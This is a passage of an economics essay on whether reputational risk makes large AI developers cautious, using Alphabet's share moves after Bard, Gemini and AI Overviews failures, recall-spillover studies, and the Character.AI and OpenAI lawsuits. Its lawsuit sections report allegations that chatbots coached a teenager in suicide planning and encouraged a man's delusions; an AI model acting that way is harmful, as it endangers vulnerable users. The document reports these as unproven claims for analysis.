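The S&P 500 lost 0.3% over the period that Fox Business used, so Alphabet's market-adjusted return was −5.1%, a loss of about $92 billion. This figure is slightly too small because Alphabet made up between 3% and 4% of the index, and its own fall caused most of the 0.3% decline that was subtracted.

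The starting date matters more. Alphabet's shares rose about 1% on the Thursday of the pause, but the S&P 500 rose 2.1% that day, after the chip-maker Nvidia reported excellent results. Alphabet therefore lost about 1% relative to the market, and including that day brings its total relative loss to roughly 6%.

Some of the 5.1% fall over these four days may have been chance. If Alphabet's shares typically move by about 1.7% a day, they typically move by about 3.4% over four days. A fall of 5.1% is one and a half times that, and a fall at least that large would happen in about one four-day period in fifteen without any scandal. Monday's fall alone was more unusual, so it is reasonable to connect it with Gemini, though it came four days after the pause.

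By Karpoff's method, nearly the whole $92 billion counts as lost reputation, because Google hadn't misstated its accounts and faced no large fine over the pictures. A 5% risk of losing that much is an expected loss of $4.6 billion, well above the $1.75 billion that made the integrated firm wait in the earlier example. If the $92 billion loss was real and permanent, Google had strong reason to be careful.

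But Alphabet's shares recovered in less than four weeks. On 18 March they closed above their level on the day of the pause, even after adjusting for the market's rise. They gained 4.6% that day on a report that Apple was discussing using Gemini in the iPhone. The scandal had evidently not put off Apple, a company known for protecting its image. The recovery suggests that investors had soon turned their attention elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that the pictures had done no damage, since the good news about Apple could have hidden it.

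Alphabet's search business shows no obvious damage either. Search revenue grew 13% year over year in the last quarter of 2023, then 14% in each of the first two quarters of 2024. If customers had left on a scale that justified a 5% fall in Alphabet's value, search revenue should have been roughly $2.3 billion a quarter lower. A loss that large would have been hard to miss, but a small one is possible, because nobody knows how fast search would have grown without the controversy.

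The pollster Nate Silver called Gemini "among the most disastrous product rollouts in the history of Silicon Valley". Judging by Alphabet's later earnings, the harm lasted about a month. A fall in the share price that reverses within a month mainly costs the people who sell before it recovers, so a manager with a long view should give it little weight. Managers whose pay or job depends on that month's price will care more. Pichai was fairly safe from angry shareholders because Google's two founders hold most of Alphabet's votes.

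### Whether falling behind costs more than failing

Bloomberg attributed Monday's fall to "renewed fears" that Google's missteps in AI were putting its search business at risk. It quoted Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, who warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI". Reitzes expected AI to change how people search regardless of what Google did. He thought this would give competitors an opening, and a larger one if many users worried about Google's errors and bias.

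His warning combines reputational and competitive losses. Google suffers a reputational loss when users leave because they no longer believe it, and a competitive loss when they leave for a rival's better way to search, which they would do even if its reputation were undamaged. The share price reflects both, but comparing the Gemini case with other falls gives some idea of which mattered more.

The closest comparison is the mistake in Bard's first advertisement, a year earlier. Google posted it on 6 February 2023. It showed someone asking what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about, and Bard answering that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004, as B&T's *Alphabet Loses $144 Billion After Bard AI Blunder* explains. (The headline is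 in Australian dollars. In American dollars the loss was about $100 billion.)

Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during the day and closed down 7.7%. A wrong fact about astronomy seems too small to explain the whole fall. Microsoft had shown off its new AI-powered Bing the day before, and Google had just held an event that told investors little about when Bard would reach search. Microsoft's shares were up about 3% at one point on the 8th.

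Rivals' share prices can help interpret such a fall. When Intel announced a delay to its next-generation chips in July 2020, its shares fell and its competitor AMD's rose, which Johannesson and colleagues attribute to investors expecting AMD to benefit. Microsoft's shares rose after Bard's mistake, which suggests that investors expected business to move from Google to Microsoft. If the mistake had made them doubt chatbots in general, Microsoft's shares should have fallen too. The rise doesn't show whether customers would move because they distrusted Google or because they preferred Bing.

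Microsoft offers a better test because it had the same kind of failure while it seemed to be winning. The following week, a researcher showed that its Bing demonstration had also contained errors, including invented financial figures, but Microsoft's shares suffered no comparable fall. Only Google's mistake fit the view that the company was losing.

Falls can also occur when no product has failed. On 7 May 2025, Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in the court case over Google's search monopoly that searches in Apple's Safari browser had dropped for the first time in 22 years. He attributed the drop to people using AI instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *Searches on Safari dipped for the first time in 22 years*). Apple was also considering adding AI search services to Safari.

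Alphabet's shares closed 7.3% lower. As with Gemini, the reported losses differ because of timing. CTech reported roughly $150 billion, which matches the closing price, while CTV News reported more than $170 billion for a fall of over 8%. Alphabet said total searches were still rising, including those from Apple users. By the Friday, it was on course to lose $115 billion over the week, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

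| Date | News | Alphabet's shares | S&P 500 | Market-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Bard's error, a day after Microsoft showed its new Bing | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.6% |
| 22–28 February 2024 | Gemini's images | −5.4% | −0.3% | −5.1% |
| 20–24 May 2024 | Absurd answers in Google search | About −0.5% | 0% | About −0.5% |
| 7 May 2025 | Falling searches in Apple's browser | −7.3% | +0.4% | −7.7% |

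The largest market-adjusted fall in the table followed a few sentences about one browser. Some of it reflected a risk to Google's contract with Apple, which cost Google about $20 billion a year and brought it a great many searches. But the news contained no scandal or error that could have reduced trust in Google. Alphabet's fall of nearly 13% in October 2026 followed disappointing advertising revenue and heavy spending on data centres, and it also had nothing to do with a failed product.

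In May 2024, Google began showing Americans AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. One recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Another, drawing on a satirical article, advised eating at least one small rock a day. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said the company had made more than a dozen technical changes in response, including limits on the use of jokes and forum posts. Google also showed summaries for fewer kinds of question, but it kept the feature and later extended it to most of the world.

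According to the theory of reputation, this failure should have been the most expensive. The mistakes appeared under Google's own name in search, its most valuable product, which no customer could mistake for an experiment. But Alphabet's shares barely moved that week. The most likely reason is that the summaries showed Google was catching up by finally putting AI into search on a large scale, so investors had little reason to revise their view of the race. Most people also seem to have found the answers funny, and the reaction might have been very different if a summary had killed someone.

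Investors' fears about competition may have been exaggerated too. Morningstar's *Alphabet* left its estimate of the company's fair value unchanged after Cue's testimony and called the reaction overblown. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the second quarter of 2025 and 15% in the third. Fortune reported that Google's share of traditional search traffic had fallen from about 93% when ChatGPT appeared to just under 90%, but over more than two years. Alphabet's shares regained their old level within about a week of Cue's testimony, mainly because the whole market rose. A quick recovery therefore doesn't show whether a scandal or a competitive threat caused the fall.

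Investors seem to have punished Google at least as much for signs of weakness against rivals as for carelessness, and perhaps mostly for weakness. Four events at one company can't settle this, especially since Bard's error and the Gemini images were signs of both weakness and carelessness. But even if the whole Gemini loss was reputational, the comparison poses a problem for the restraint view. In the earlier inequality, a firm with a very large legacy business waits only if p × s is greater than w, where p is the chance of failure, s is the share of the business a failure would destroy, and w is the share the firm loses by waiting. If s is 5.1% and p is 5%, p × s is only 0.26%. A manager who had seen Alphabet lose 7.7% of its value over a hint that Google was losing searches could easily believe that a long delay would cost more than that.

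A sensible manager might instead conclude from Bard that a hurried launch can make a company look further behind than a delay would. After the error, Google's spokesperson said it showed the importance of rigorous testing and announced that outside testers would start trying Bard that week. That lesson would encourage companies to do more testing of whatever investors and journalists are likely to see at a launch, but it gives them much less reason to look for faults that take years to appear.

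### Studies of many firms

One company's share price is noisy, so economists prefer to average over many events. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, did this for 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and fell further in recent years. Small firms lost a larger percentage of their value than large firms.

The last finding counts against the idea that large firms have the most to fear, although it isn't decisive. Alphabet's 5.1% loss came to $92 billion, more than a specialised lab worth $10 billion could lose even if it failed. But a large firm also gains more from an early release if it can put the product in front of a billion people. If its possible gains grow with its size while the percentage it risks shrinks, being large may not make it more careful.

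Song and colleagues also found that accuracy failures cost companies the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and then fairness. Bard's mistake was about accuracy, so its large cost fits this ranking. The complaint about Gemini's pictures was partly about historical accuracy but largely about fairness, so the loss should have been small. The size of the fall is therefore another hint that investors were worried about something besides the pictures. Safety's second place is also discouraging, because a dangerous answer can be much more harmful than a wrong one that embarrasses the company.

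Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, reported a far larger effect. The American banks and financial firms in their study lost an average of 21.04% in the short term after AI incidents, while the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. That average comes from only five firms, however, so one very large loss could account for most of it. They also found that firms with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms. Some of the affected firms may already have been in trouble, which would make investors quicker to sell on bad news. A figure from five financial firms is almost no guide to what Microsoft or Alphabet would lose.

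In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) studied cyber incidents at 119 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies lost an average of 0.89% of their market value over the three days around the news, about the same as in earlier studies. By the usual test, an average loss that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The losses totaled $277 billion.

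The usual test assumes that each incident is a separate piece of evidence and that prices are no more erratic than normal when bad news arrives. Neither was true. The hacked companies resembled one another, so their shares tended to rise and fall together. Even a small overlap matters a great deal in a large sample. With n incidents and an average correlation of ρ between them, the true uncertainty is larger than the usual estimate by a factor of

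√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 incidents and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.7, so a result that seemed three standard errors from zero, and therefore almost certainly real, would be less than two away and might well be due to chance. When Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, the average effect of a cyber incident was no longer statistically significant.

Some effects did survive. Incidents in which hackers exposed data cost companies 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost them 5.21%. This suggests investors punish particular kinds of failure rather than failure in general. Studies of AI incidents are probably even more prone to the statistical problem, because so many incidents involve the same few technology companies, and news about one AI company often moves the shares of the others.

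Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) asked in *The Social Risks of Generative AI* whether investors worry about AI failures before they happen. They treated ChatGPT's release as the moment the risks became obvious, and compared companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance problems. Over the next two weeks, companies with low scores did about 4 percentage points worse than companies with high ones. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and scores on social issues, such as data security, mattered most.

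Stock analysts didn't lower their profit forecasts for these companies, but the price of insurance against a sudden collapse in their shares rose. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started demanding a higher return for holding companies that might suffer an AI disaster. If a company's profits are steady, raising the required return from 8% to just 8.33% reduces its value by 4%. The same pattern appeared in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed Sam Altman. His dismissal raised worries about safety but revealed nothing new about what AI could do.

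This is perhaps the best evidence that financial markets can restrain a company before anything goes wrong, since a careless company would pay more for its capital every year. However, Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology firms because they wanted to study companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. A bank that buys a chatbot gets few of the profits of the AI race and has little need to win it, so investors may well reward a bank for caution that they would punish at Google. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which is based on 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles, found that the market treated different types of AI risk differently, which is another reason to be careful in generalising. News about regulation and policy explained much of the pattern the paper examined most closely.

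### Failures too small for investors to notice

Nobody seems to have published a market-adjusted loss for a specific AI failure at an integrated firm in 2025 or 2026, though there have been many failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 and matched 1,901 of them to the financial filings of the companies involved. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents.

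American companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. In another 23, a company rewrote a warning to mention the product or harm involved. Companies' disclosures did not specifically reflect the rest. One explanation they give is that an incident such as a misleading AI image in Google search may be too small to matter to investors in a company with Alphabet's revenue. A $400 million loss would have equaled about 0.1% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue but could put a start-up out of business.

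An incident may have been costly even if the company's filings don't mention it. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what they lost, and lawyers may advise a company to say as little as possible. They also cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already warned of that kind of risk. A general warning may therefore reduce the market's reaction to a later failure. Most large developers now publish such warnings every year.

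In the cases where Allmendinger and colleagues could link an incident to a change in a company's behaviour, the pressure had come from regulators, courts or the press. Meta closed Facebook's face-recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois. Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after one of them injured a pedestrian in October 2023. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. In Karpoff's sample, legal penalties made up less than a tenth of the loss. Meta's settlement was less than 1% of its annual revenue, but Meta withdrew the face-recognition system after the settlement, which no fall in its share price had led it to do.

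## Whether a failure in one product hurts the firm's other products

In the first invented example, the integrated firm feared losing $300 million, of which $240 million came from products other than its chatbot. The fear of losing that $240 million restrains the firm only if a bad chatbot would drive customers away from its search engine or office software. Economists and marketing researchers have tested this idea on toys and cars, and found that customers often turn against similar products, sometimes including those of innocent rivals, but keep buying the other goods of the company at fault.

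### The 2007 toy recalls

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and almost all came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) used these recalls to study which other toys parents stopped buying.

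Freedman and her colleagues studied monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, sorted into 13 categories, and concentrated on Christmas. Shops remove recalled toys at once, and 78% of the toys recalled in 2007 were no longer selling. Any fall in sales therefore had to come from toys that had not been recalled, which makes this an unusually clean test of spillovers.

If a company had recalled a toy vehicle, for example, its sales of toy vehicles fell by about 30% compared with its other toys, though this estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only by a loose standard. Companies with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys than in 2005. But a company that recalled one kind of toy suffered no extra loss on its other kinds, and did better with them than companies without recalls.

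The 25% is the least secure of these figures because it is only a change over time, and something besides the recalls may have hurt toy sales in late 2007. Shoppers hadn't stopped spending in general, though, since book sales were flat and video game sales grew by 43%. Parents also seem to have switched to more expensive toys, because the number of toys sold across the whole market at Christmas fell 25% from 2006, after adjusting for how each year had started, but spending on them fell only 17%.

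Mattel, the largest toy producer, had 12 recalls in 2007, and its Christmas sales fell by 18%, a smaller drop than the market's. Of the four large companies with recalls, only RC2, which made mostly toy vehicles, did worse than the market. Freedman and colleagues suggest that parents who gave up on one kind of toy bought another kind instead, often from the same company, so a company with a wide range keeps those customers. They conclude that lost sales may not be a very large penalty for a big enough company. People who expect integrated firms to race would say something similar about AI.

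Parents may have kept buying the companies' other toys because they didn't know who made them. Mattel had sold the toys in its best-known recall under the Fisher-Price name. The large companies may also have won customers back with advertising and discounts, in which case the recalls cost them money that sales figures don't include. According to *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, NBER's summary of the study, shares in toy companies with recalls fell 25.6% between May and the end of the year, while shares in other toy companies fell 7.6%. Investors evidently expected the recalls to cost the companies responsible more than the others.

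Two of the recalls help to separate blame on the company from blame on the character's name, because several companies make toys based on each character. RC2 recalled 1.7 million wooden trains and accessories based on Thomas the Tank Engine. Mattel recalled 967,000 toys, most of them based on Dora the Explorer or Sesame Street. The table gives the change in Christmas sales from 2006 to 2007, adjusted as before. "Same kind" means vehicles for Thomas, and figures and playsets for Dora.

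| Toys | After RC2's Thomas recalls | After Mattel's Dora recall |
|---|---|---|
| The company's toys with that character, same kind | Down 58.5% | Down 53% |
| The company's toys without that character, same kind | A similar fall | Down 38% |
| The company's toys with that character, other kinds | Too few to measure | Slight rise |
| The company's toys without that character, other kinds | Slight rise | Down 12% |
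| Other companies' toys with that character, other kinds | Down more than 40% | Up more than 40% |

Both companies lost more than half their sales of the toys most like the ones they had recalled. The shared name hurt other Thomas toys but helped other Dora toys. Freedman and colleagues think this difference depends on how alike the products are. Thomas toys from different makers resemble one another, so parents may not have known which ones were dangerous. A Dora figure is easier to tell apart from other Dora toys, and parents whose children wanted Dora apparently bought other Dora toys instead. This explanation fits both cases, but two cases are too few to prove it.

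When more than 100 articles mentioned a recall within a month, the company's sales of that kind of toy fell by roughly a third, or by about half if the problem was lead. Recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect. All the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so part of this pattern could be specific to Mattel.

### Cars with the same badge

The toy example may understate the danger to a company like Google, whose name appears on most of what it sells. Cars are a closer comparison because every buyer can see the maker's badge.

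Sullivan (1990), in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, found that American drivers' reports of the Audi 5000 accelerating on its own reduced demand for other Audi models too. US regulators later attributed most of the incidents to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, so the other models lost demand even though the 5000 was mostly not at fault. Sullivan also found that Jaguar's other cars benefited when the company brought out its first major new model in 17 years.

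*The cloud and its silver lining* (Giannetti and Srinivasan, 2021) examined 559 recalls and the monthly US sales of 124 car models between 2006 and 2015. It excluded any model that its maker had recalled in the previous year, to isolate the effects of other cars' recalls. Its results imply, for example, that a recall of the Toyota Corolla would reduce sales of the Camry, which is sold under the same brand. A recall of a Lexus, which Toyota also makes, would have no measurable effect on Camry sales. A recall of the Honda Accord would increase them, because buyers who want a reliable Japanese car would look for a substitute.

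The damage to other cars of the same brand was smaller if they were expensive or heavily advertised. Judging by the published coefficients, it may be quite small for an ordinary car with a large advertising budget. Rich companies can probably buy some protection from spillovers by advertising.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal hurt other German carmakers. In 2015 the company admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to cheat in pollution tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' annual US sales by 34.6%, and that buyers valued each of their vehicles at $2,057 less on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Bachmann and colleagues put the loss at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. This was the net effect, after counting the buyers whom BMW and Mercedes-Benz gained from Volkswagen.

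Car buyers learn little about Honda from an ordinary Toyota recall, since the two companies have different factories and suppliers. Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud gave them more reason to suspect other German carmakers, because several of them also sold diesel cars. That suspicion had some basis. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, agreed to pay US authorities $1.5 billion over claims that it had also cheated on emissions.

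The evidence from groceries is thinner. *The Impact of Brand Extension Introduction on Consumer Choice* (Swaminathan, Fox and Reddy, 2001) tracked households' recorded purchases of six brand extensions, which are new products sold under an existing name. People who tried a successful extension became more likely to buy the original brand, especially if they hadn't used it before. For unsuccessful extensions, the study found evidence only of potential harm to the original brand, though people often cite it as proof of actual harm.

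Customers in these studies seem to have judged other products by whether they might have the same fault. A shared name can make customers suspect one, particularly when the products are alike, but it isn't enough on its own, as the Dora toys showed. Other cars with the same owner but a different name suffered little harm. When customers suspected an industry-wide cause, such as Chinese paint or diesel software, they punished companies that had done nothing wrong.

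### AI built into older products

Google now uses the name Gemini for its chatbot and for AI features in email, documents and phones. Microsoft does much the same with Copilot. If Gemini gave someone dangerous medical advice, that person would have good reason to doubt the AI answers above their search results, because closely related models generate both. They would have much less reason to doubt the directions in Google Maps. Loss of trust should therefore spread strongly among a firm's AI features but only weakly to its other products.

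In the earlier example, the integrated firm waited because a serious failure would destroy 2% of its $1.5 trillion legacy business. It would have released its model if that share had been below 1%. Suppose that products with the AI built in make up a fifth of the legacy business, and that a failure would not hurt the rest. The firm then waits only if a failure would destroy more than 5% of the value of those products. If they made up four-fifths of the business, the threshold would be 1.25%. A firm that adds one model to everything it sells should become more careful with that model, though it also has more to gain from releasing it.

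A firm can often limit the loss by removing the AI and keeping the product, which toy companies could not do with toys coated in lead paint. After Google's AI search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza, Google showed summaries for fewer questions, and the search engine kept working.

The harm also depends on what the product is for. The analyst Dexter Thillien called a wrong answer "not great for a search engine" in an article carried by Fortune (2023). An office worker who gets a bad draft from Copilot can correct it before anyone else reads it. AI mistakes therefore probably threaten search more than word processing, at least until office software acts without anyone checking.

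Mattel's sales also raise the possibility that an AI failure could help a legacy business. If a scandal made people distrust chatbots in general, many would go back to ordinary web search, where Google has long earned most of its money. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older product for those customers to return to, much as RC2 had few toys besides vehicles. A general loss of trust in AI would therefore threaten specialised labs more than integrated firms, whereas the restraint view depends on the opposite. Such a scandal would still hurt Google, which has spent enormous sums on data centres for AI, but its search business would offset some of the loss.

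A general loss of trust would also hurt competitors, as the toy recalls did. Mattel had no reason to consider its rivals' lost sales when it decided how closely to inspect its suppliers' paint. According to NBER's summary of the toy study, companies may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry.

One recent lawsuit involves AI inside an older product that customers could easily stop buying. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a case that reached a federal court in California in November 2026. A North Carolina couple allege that Google negligently put a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued Chromebooks, and that Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide. Schools were buying Chromebooks, which are laptops that run Google's software, long before Gemini existed. The claims are unproven, but a school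 that believed them might replace the laptops as well as turn off Gemini. Unlike a parent in a toy shop, the school would know which company was responsible.

### Ways of keeping AI at a distance

A firm that expects occasional failures from its AI can try to stop customers from connecting them with its other products. The easiest way is to call the AI product an experiment, as Google did with Bard. People expect less from an experiment, so a mistake gives them less reason to doubt the company's finished products. However, the label had little effect on investors. Google had already described Bard as experimental when an error in the chatbot's first advertisement took about $100 billion off Alphabet's value. Such a label is also hard to keep using once hundreds of millions of people rely on the product.

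Limited testing is more likely to protect the firm's other products than a label or a different name, which reduces only the blame. Google let small groups try guided demonstrations of LaMDA, and Microsoft first offered its office assistant to about 20 companies. Few people see the mistakes in a small trial, and in the toy study, recalls that newspapers mostly ignored had no visible effect on sales. A trial can also reduce the harm itself, because it lets the firm find faults before they reach everyone.

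The Lexus result suggests that a separate brand name should protect a legacy business well. Freedman and colleagues noted that toy companies have a reason to weaken the association between their brands and to announce recalls under the brand's name instead of the company's. The large AI developers have mostly done the opposite. Google replaced the name Bard with Gemini and then used that name across its products, and Microsoft did the same with Copilot, which replaced Bing Chat.

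Swaminathan and her colleagues found that households that already used a brand were more likely to try its extension, but no more likely to buy it a second time. A familiar name therefore helps most when a company wants people to try something new, which may be why Google and Microsoft used theirs while trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Their choice suggests that they expected to gain more than they lost by sharing the name. Either they thought a very damaging failure was unlikely, or they thought customers wouldn't hold it against the rest of the business.

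### Microsoft and OpenAI

A firm can distance itself further from a risky product by letting another company sell it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later, in return for a share of its profits and the right to use its models. ChatGPT carries OpenAI's name, so OpenAI receives most of the blame when something goes wrong. Families have sued OpenAI over several deaths, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine. OpenAI denied that its products were responsible for his death (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

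Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI protects its reputation less when it puts OpenAI's models into its own products. In February 2023, newspapers attributed a chatbot's disturbing conversations to Bing, although OpenAI had built the model. Microsoft can also be sued over a product sold under OpenAI's name. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued both companies, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions.

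The earlier example shows roughly how much distance a firm needs. Suppose the integrated firm doesn't release the model itself but owns 27% of a lab that does, about the share of OpenAI that Microsoft held after the 2025 restructuring. Its share of the $1 billion gain is $270 million, and its share of the lab's $250 million expected loss is $67.5 million. Its expected net gain is therefore $202.5 million, before any damage to its legacy business.

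At a 5% chance of failure, that surplus covers about $4 billion of damage, or 0.27% of the legacy business. The firm feared a loss of 2% if it released the model under its own name. Owning part of the lab is therefore profitable if the distance between the firm and the lab prevents at least seven-eighths of that loss. If a separate name works as well for AI as it does for Lexus, it would prevent nearly all of the loss. The expected damage to society is $5 billion whichever company releases the model.

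Microsoft may also have less say over safety than it would with its own product. Such a buffer weakens both the firm's motive to be careful and its ability to insist on care.

### Google and Character.AI

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release their chatbot, and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later told a16z, which had invested in the start-up, that they left because there was "just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" and they wanted to "maximally accelerate". His remark is an unusually clear statement of the view that reputational risk restrains large firms.

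Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public in 2022. Its users talk to characters, most of them created by other users and many based on celebrities or fictional people. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). App stores listed the app as suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024.

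Google soon had a financial interest in the service. In May 2023 it agreed to supply Character.AI with cloud computing and specialised chips, and received a convertible note (a loan that the lender can turn into shares). In August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion, about 0.7% of Alphabet's revenue in the following year, in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. It also gave up the note and rehired both founders and several other important employees. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini.

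In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. A Google spokesman said Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

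In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, accepting two ways in which Google might be liable. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied part of Character.AI's product, because the founders had first built the underlying model at Google and the app couldn't have run without Google's chips. She also alleged that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute a dangerous product.

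Garcia's lawyers used Google's own caution to argue that it knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. Google employees had researched the dangers of chatbots like LaMDA, including the risk that users would read too much meaning into what the chatbots wrote, and Google had cited its safety policies when it refused to release LaMDA. The judge decided that this could support an inference that Google knew. Internal warnings can therefore leave a company worse off in court if it then helps another company sell a similar product. That might deter firms from supporting less careful ones, but it might also deter them from writing the warnings down.

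Garcia's complaint also alleged that the founders had set up Character.AI to avoid Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand. In this account, the 2024 deal brought them back to Google and left behind "a shell of a company". Shazeer's own account is that he and his cofounder were frustrated engineers who left to move faster, which explains the same events without any such plan. The judge had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, and no trial tested them.

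In his commentary on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman objected that the court hadn't yet seen what Google or Character.AI did about the risks after 2021. He also worried that the court's reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for harm done by other companies' products that contained its model. Developers might respond by not sharing their models with other companies. Integrated firms would then be unable to earn money from AI that they don't want to sell under their own names.

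The courts never ruled on the point because the companies settled. In filings of 7 January 2026, Google, Character.AI and the two founders reported an agreement with Garcia, and they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Nolan described it as a settlement in principle, with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

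In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In November, a court approved rules for selling the rest of its assets (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)).

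### Whether distance worked, and for whom

Google seems to have avoided a customer backlash because the app didn't carry its name. Its search revenue kept growing by roughly 10% to 17% a year while the lawsuits were in the news. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody has measured how many people connected the two companies, but a sizable boycott would probably have been visible.

It protected Google much less in court, where lawyers could trace the chips, the money and the founders' careers to Google. Google had to defend itself for more than a year and then settle. With the start-up bankrupt, anyone who sues over past harm has more reason to pursue Google, the only one of the two that can certainly pay. Liability can reach a firm through connections its customers never notice, so it may be a better check on this kind of arrangement than reputation is.

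Character.AI had no business besides its chatbot, and it lost nearly everything, though its legal troubles weren't the only cause. The risk of losing the whole business didn't make it cautious at the start. By the time of these losses, its founders had already left for well-paid jobs at Google, and one of them, Shazeer, has since moved to OpenAI, as Harrison Dupré reported.

Google's refusal to release LaMDA moved some risk to Character.AI, a start-up with less to protect, but on balance it probably reduced the total harm in the years that followed. Google Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users when De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to put LaMDA into it, while people had downloaded Character.AI more than 10 million times by November 2024. These figures measure different things, and the second is only a minimum, but a chatbot in Assistant would probably have reached many more people.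 Google would probably have set stricter rules for children and romantic conversations, but even if it had protected each user far better, the chatbot could have done more harm in total because it had more users. Google's decision to supply Character.AI with chips probably offset some of the benefit of its refusal.

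## Which harms reputation punishes

The children in the Character.AI lawsuits had used its chatbots, so other parents had reason to keep their children off the app. But many of the people AI could harm have no dealings with the company that built it. Research on corporate misconduct suggests that a company's fear for its reputation does little to protect them.

### Cheated customers and polluted rivers

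Jonathan Karpoff found that companies that publish false accounts lose far more from the damage to their reputation than from fines. He has long argued that the size of the reputational loss depends on whom a company harms. Customers, suppliers and investors who learn that a company cheated people like them expect it to do so again, so they leave or demand better terms. If the victims don't do business with the company, its trading partners learn nothing that affects their own dealings with it.

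*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) tested the claim about strangers on 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. The paper measured how each company's shares moved over the two days around the first press report, then compared the loss with the legal penalties, using 148 cases with documented fines. The asset manager Mirova gives the main figures in a summary of the paper. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with the law was $93.6 million. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62%.

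The penalties were therefore more than enough to explain what shareholders lost. When Karpoff and his colleagues left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained unexplained, but that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shareholders lost more when fines were larger, and the type of environmental harm made no difference. In earlier work on fraud, where the victims trade with the company, the same researchers had attributed over 90% of the cost to lost reputation.

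Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They also found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data, where share prices fell less. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to companies' market value. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication isn't fully independent.

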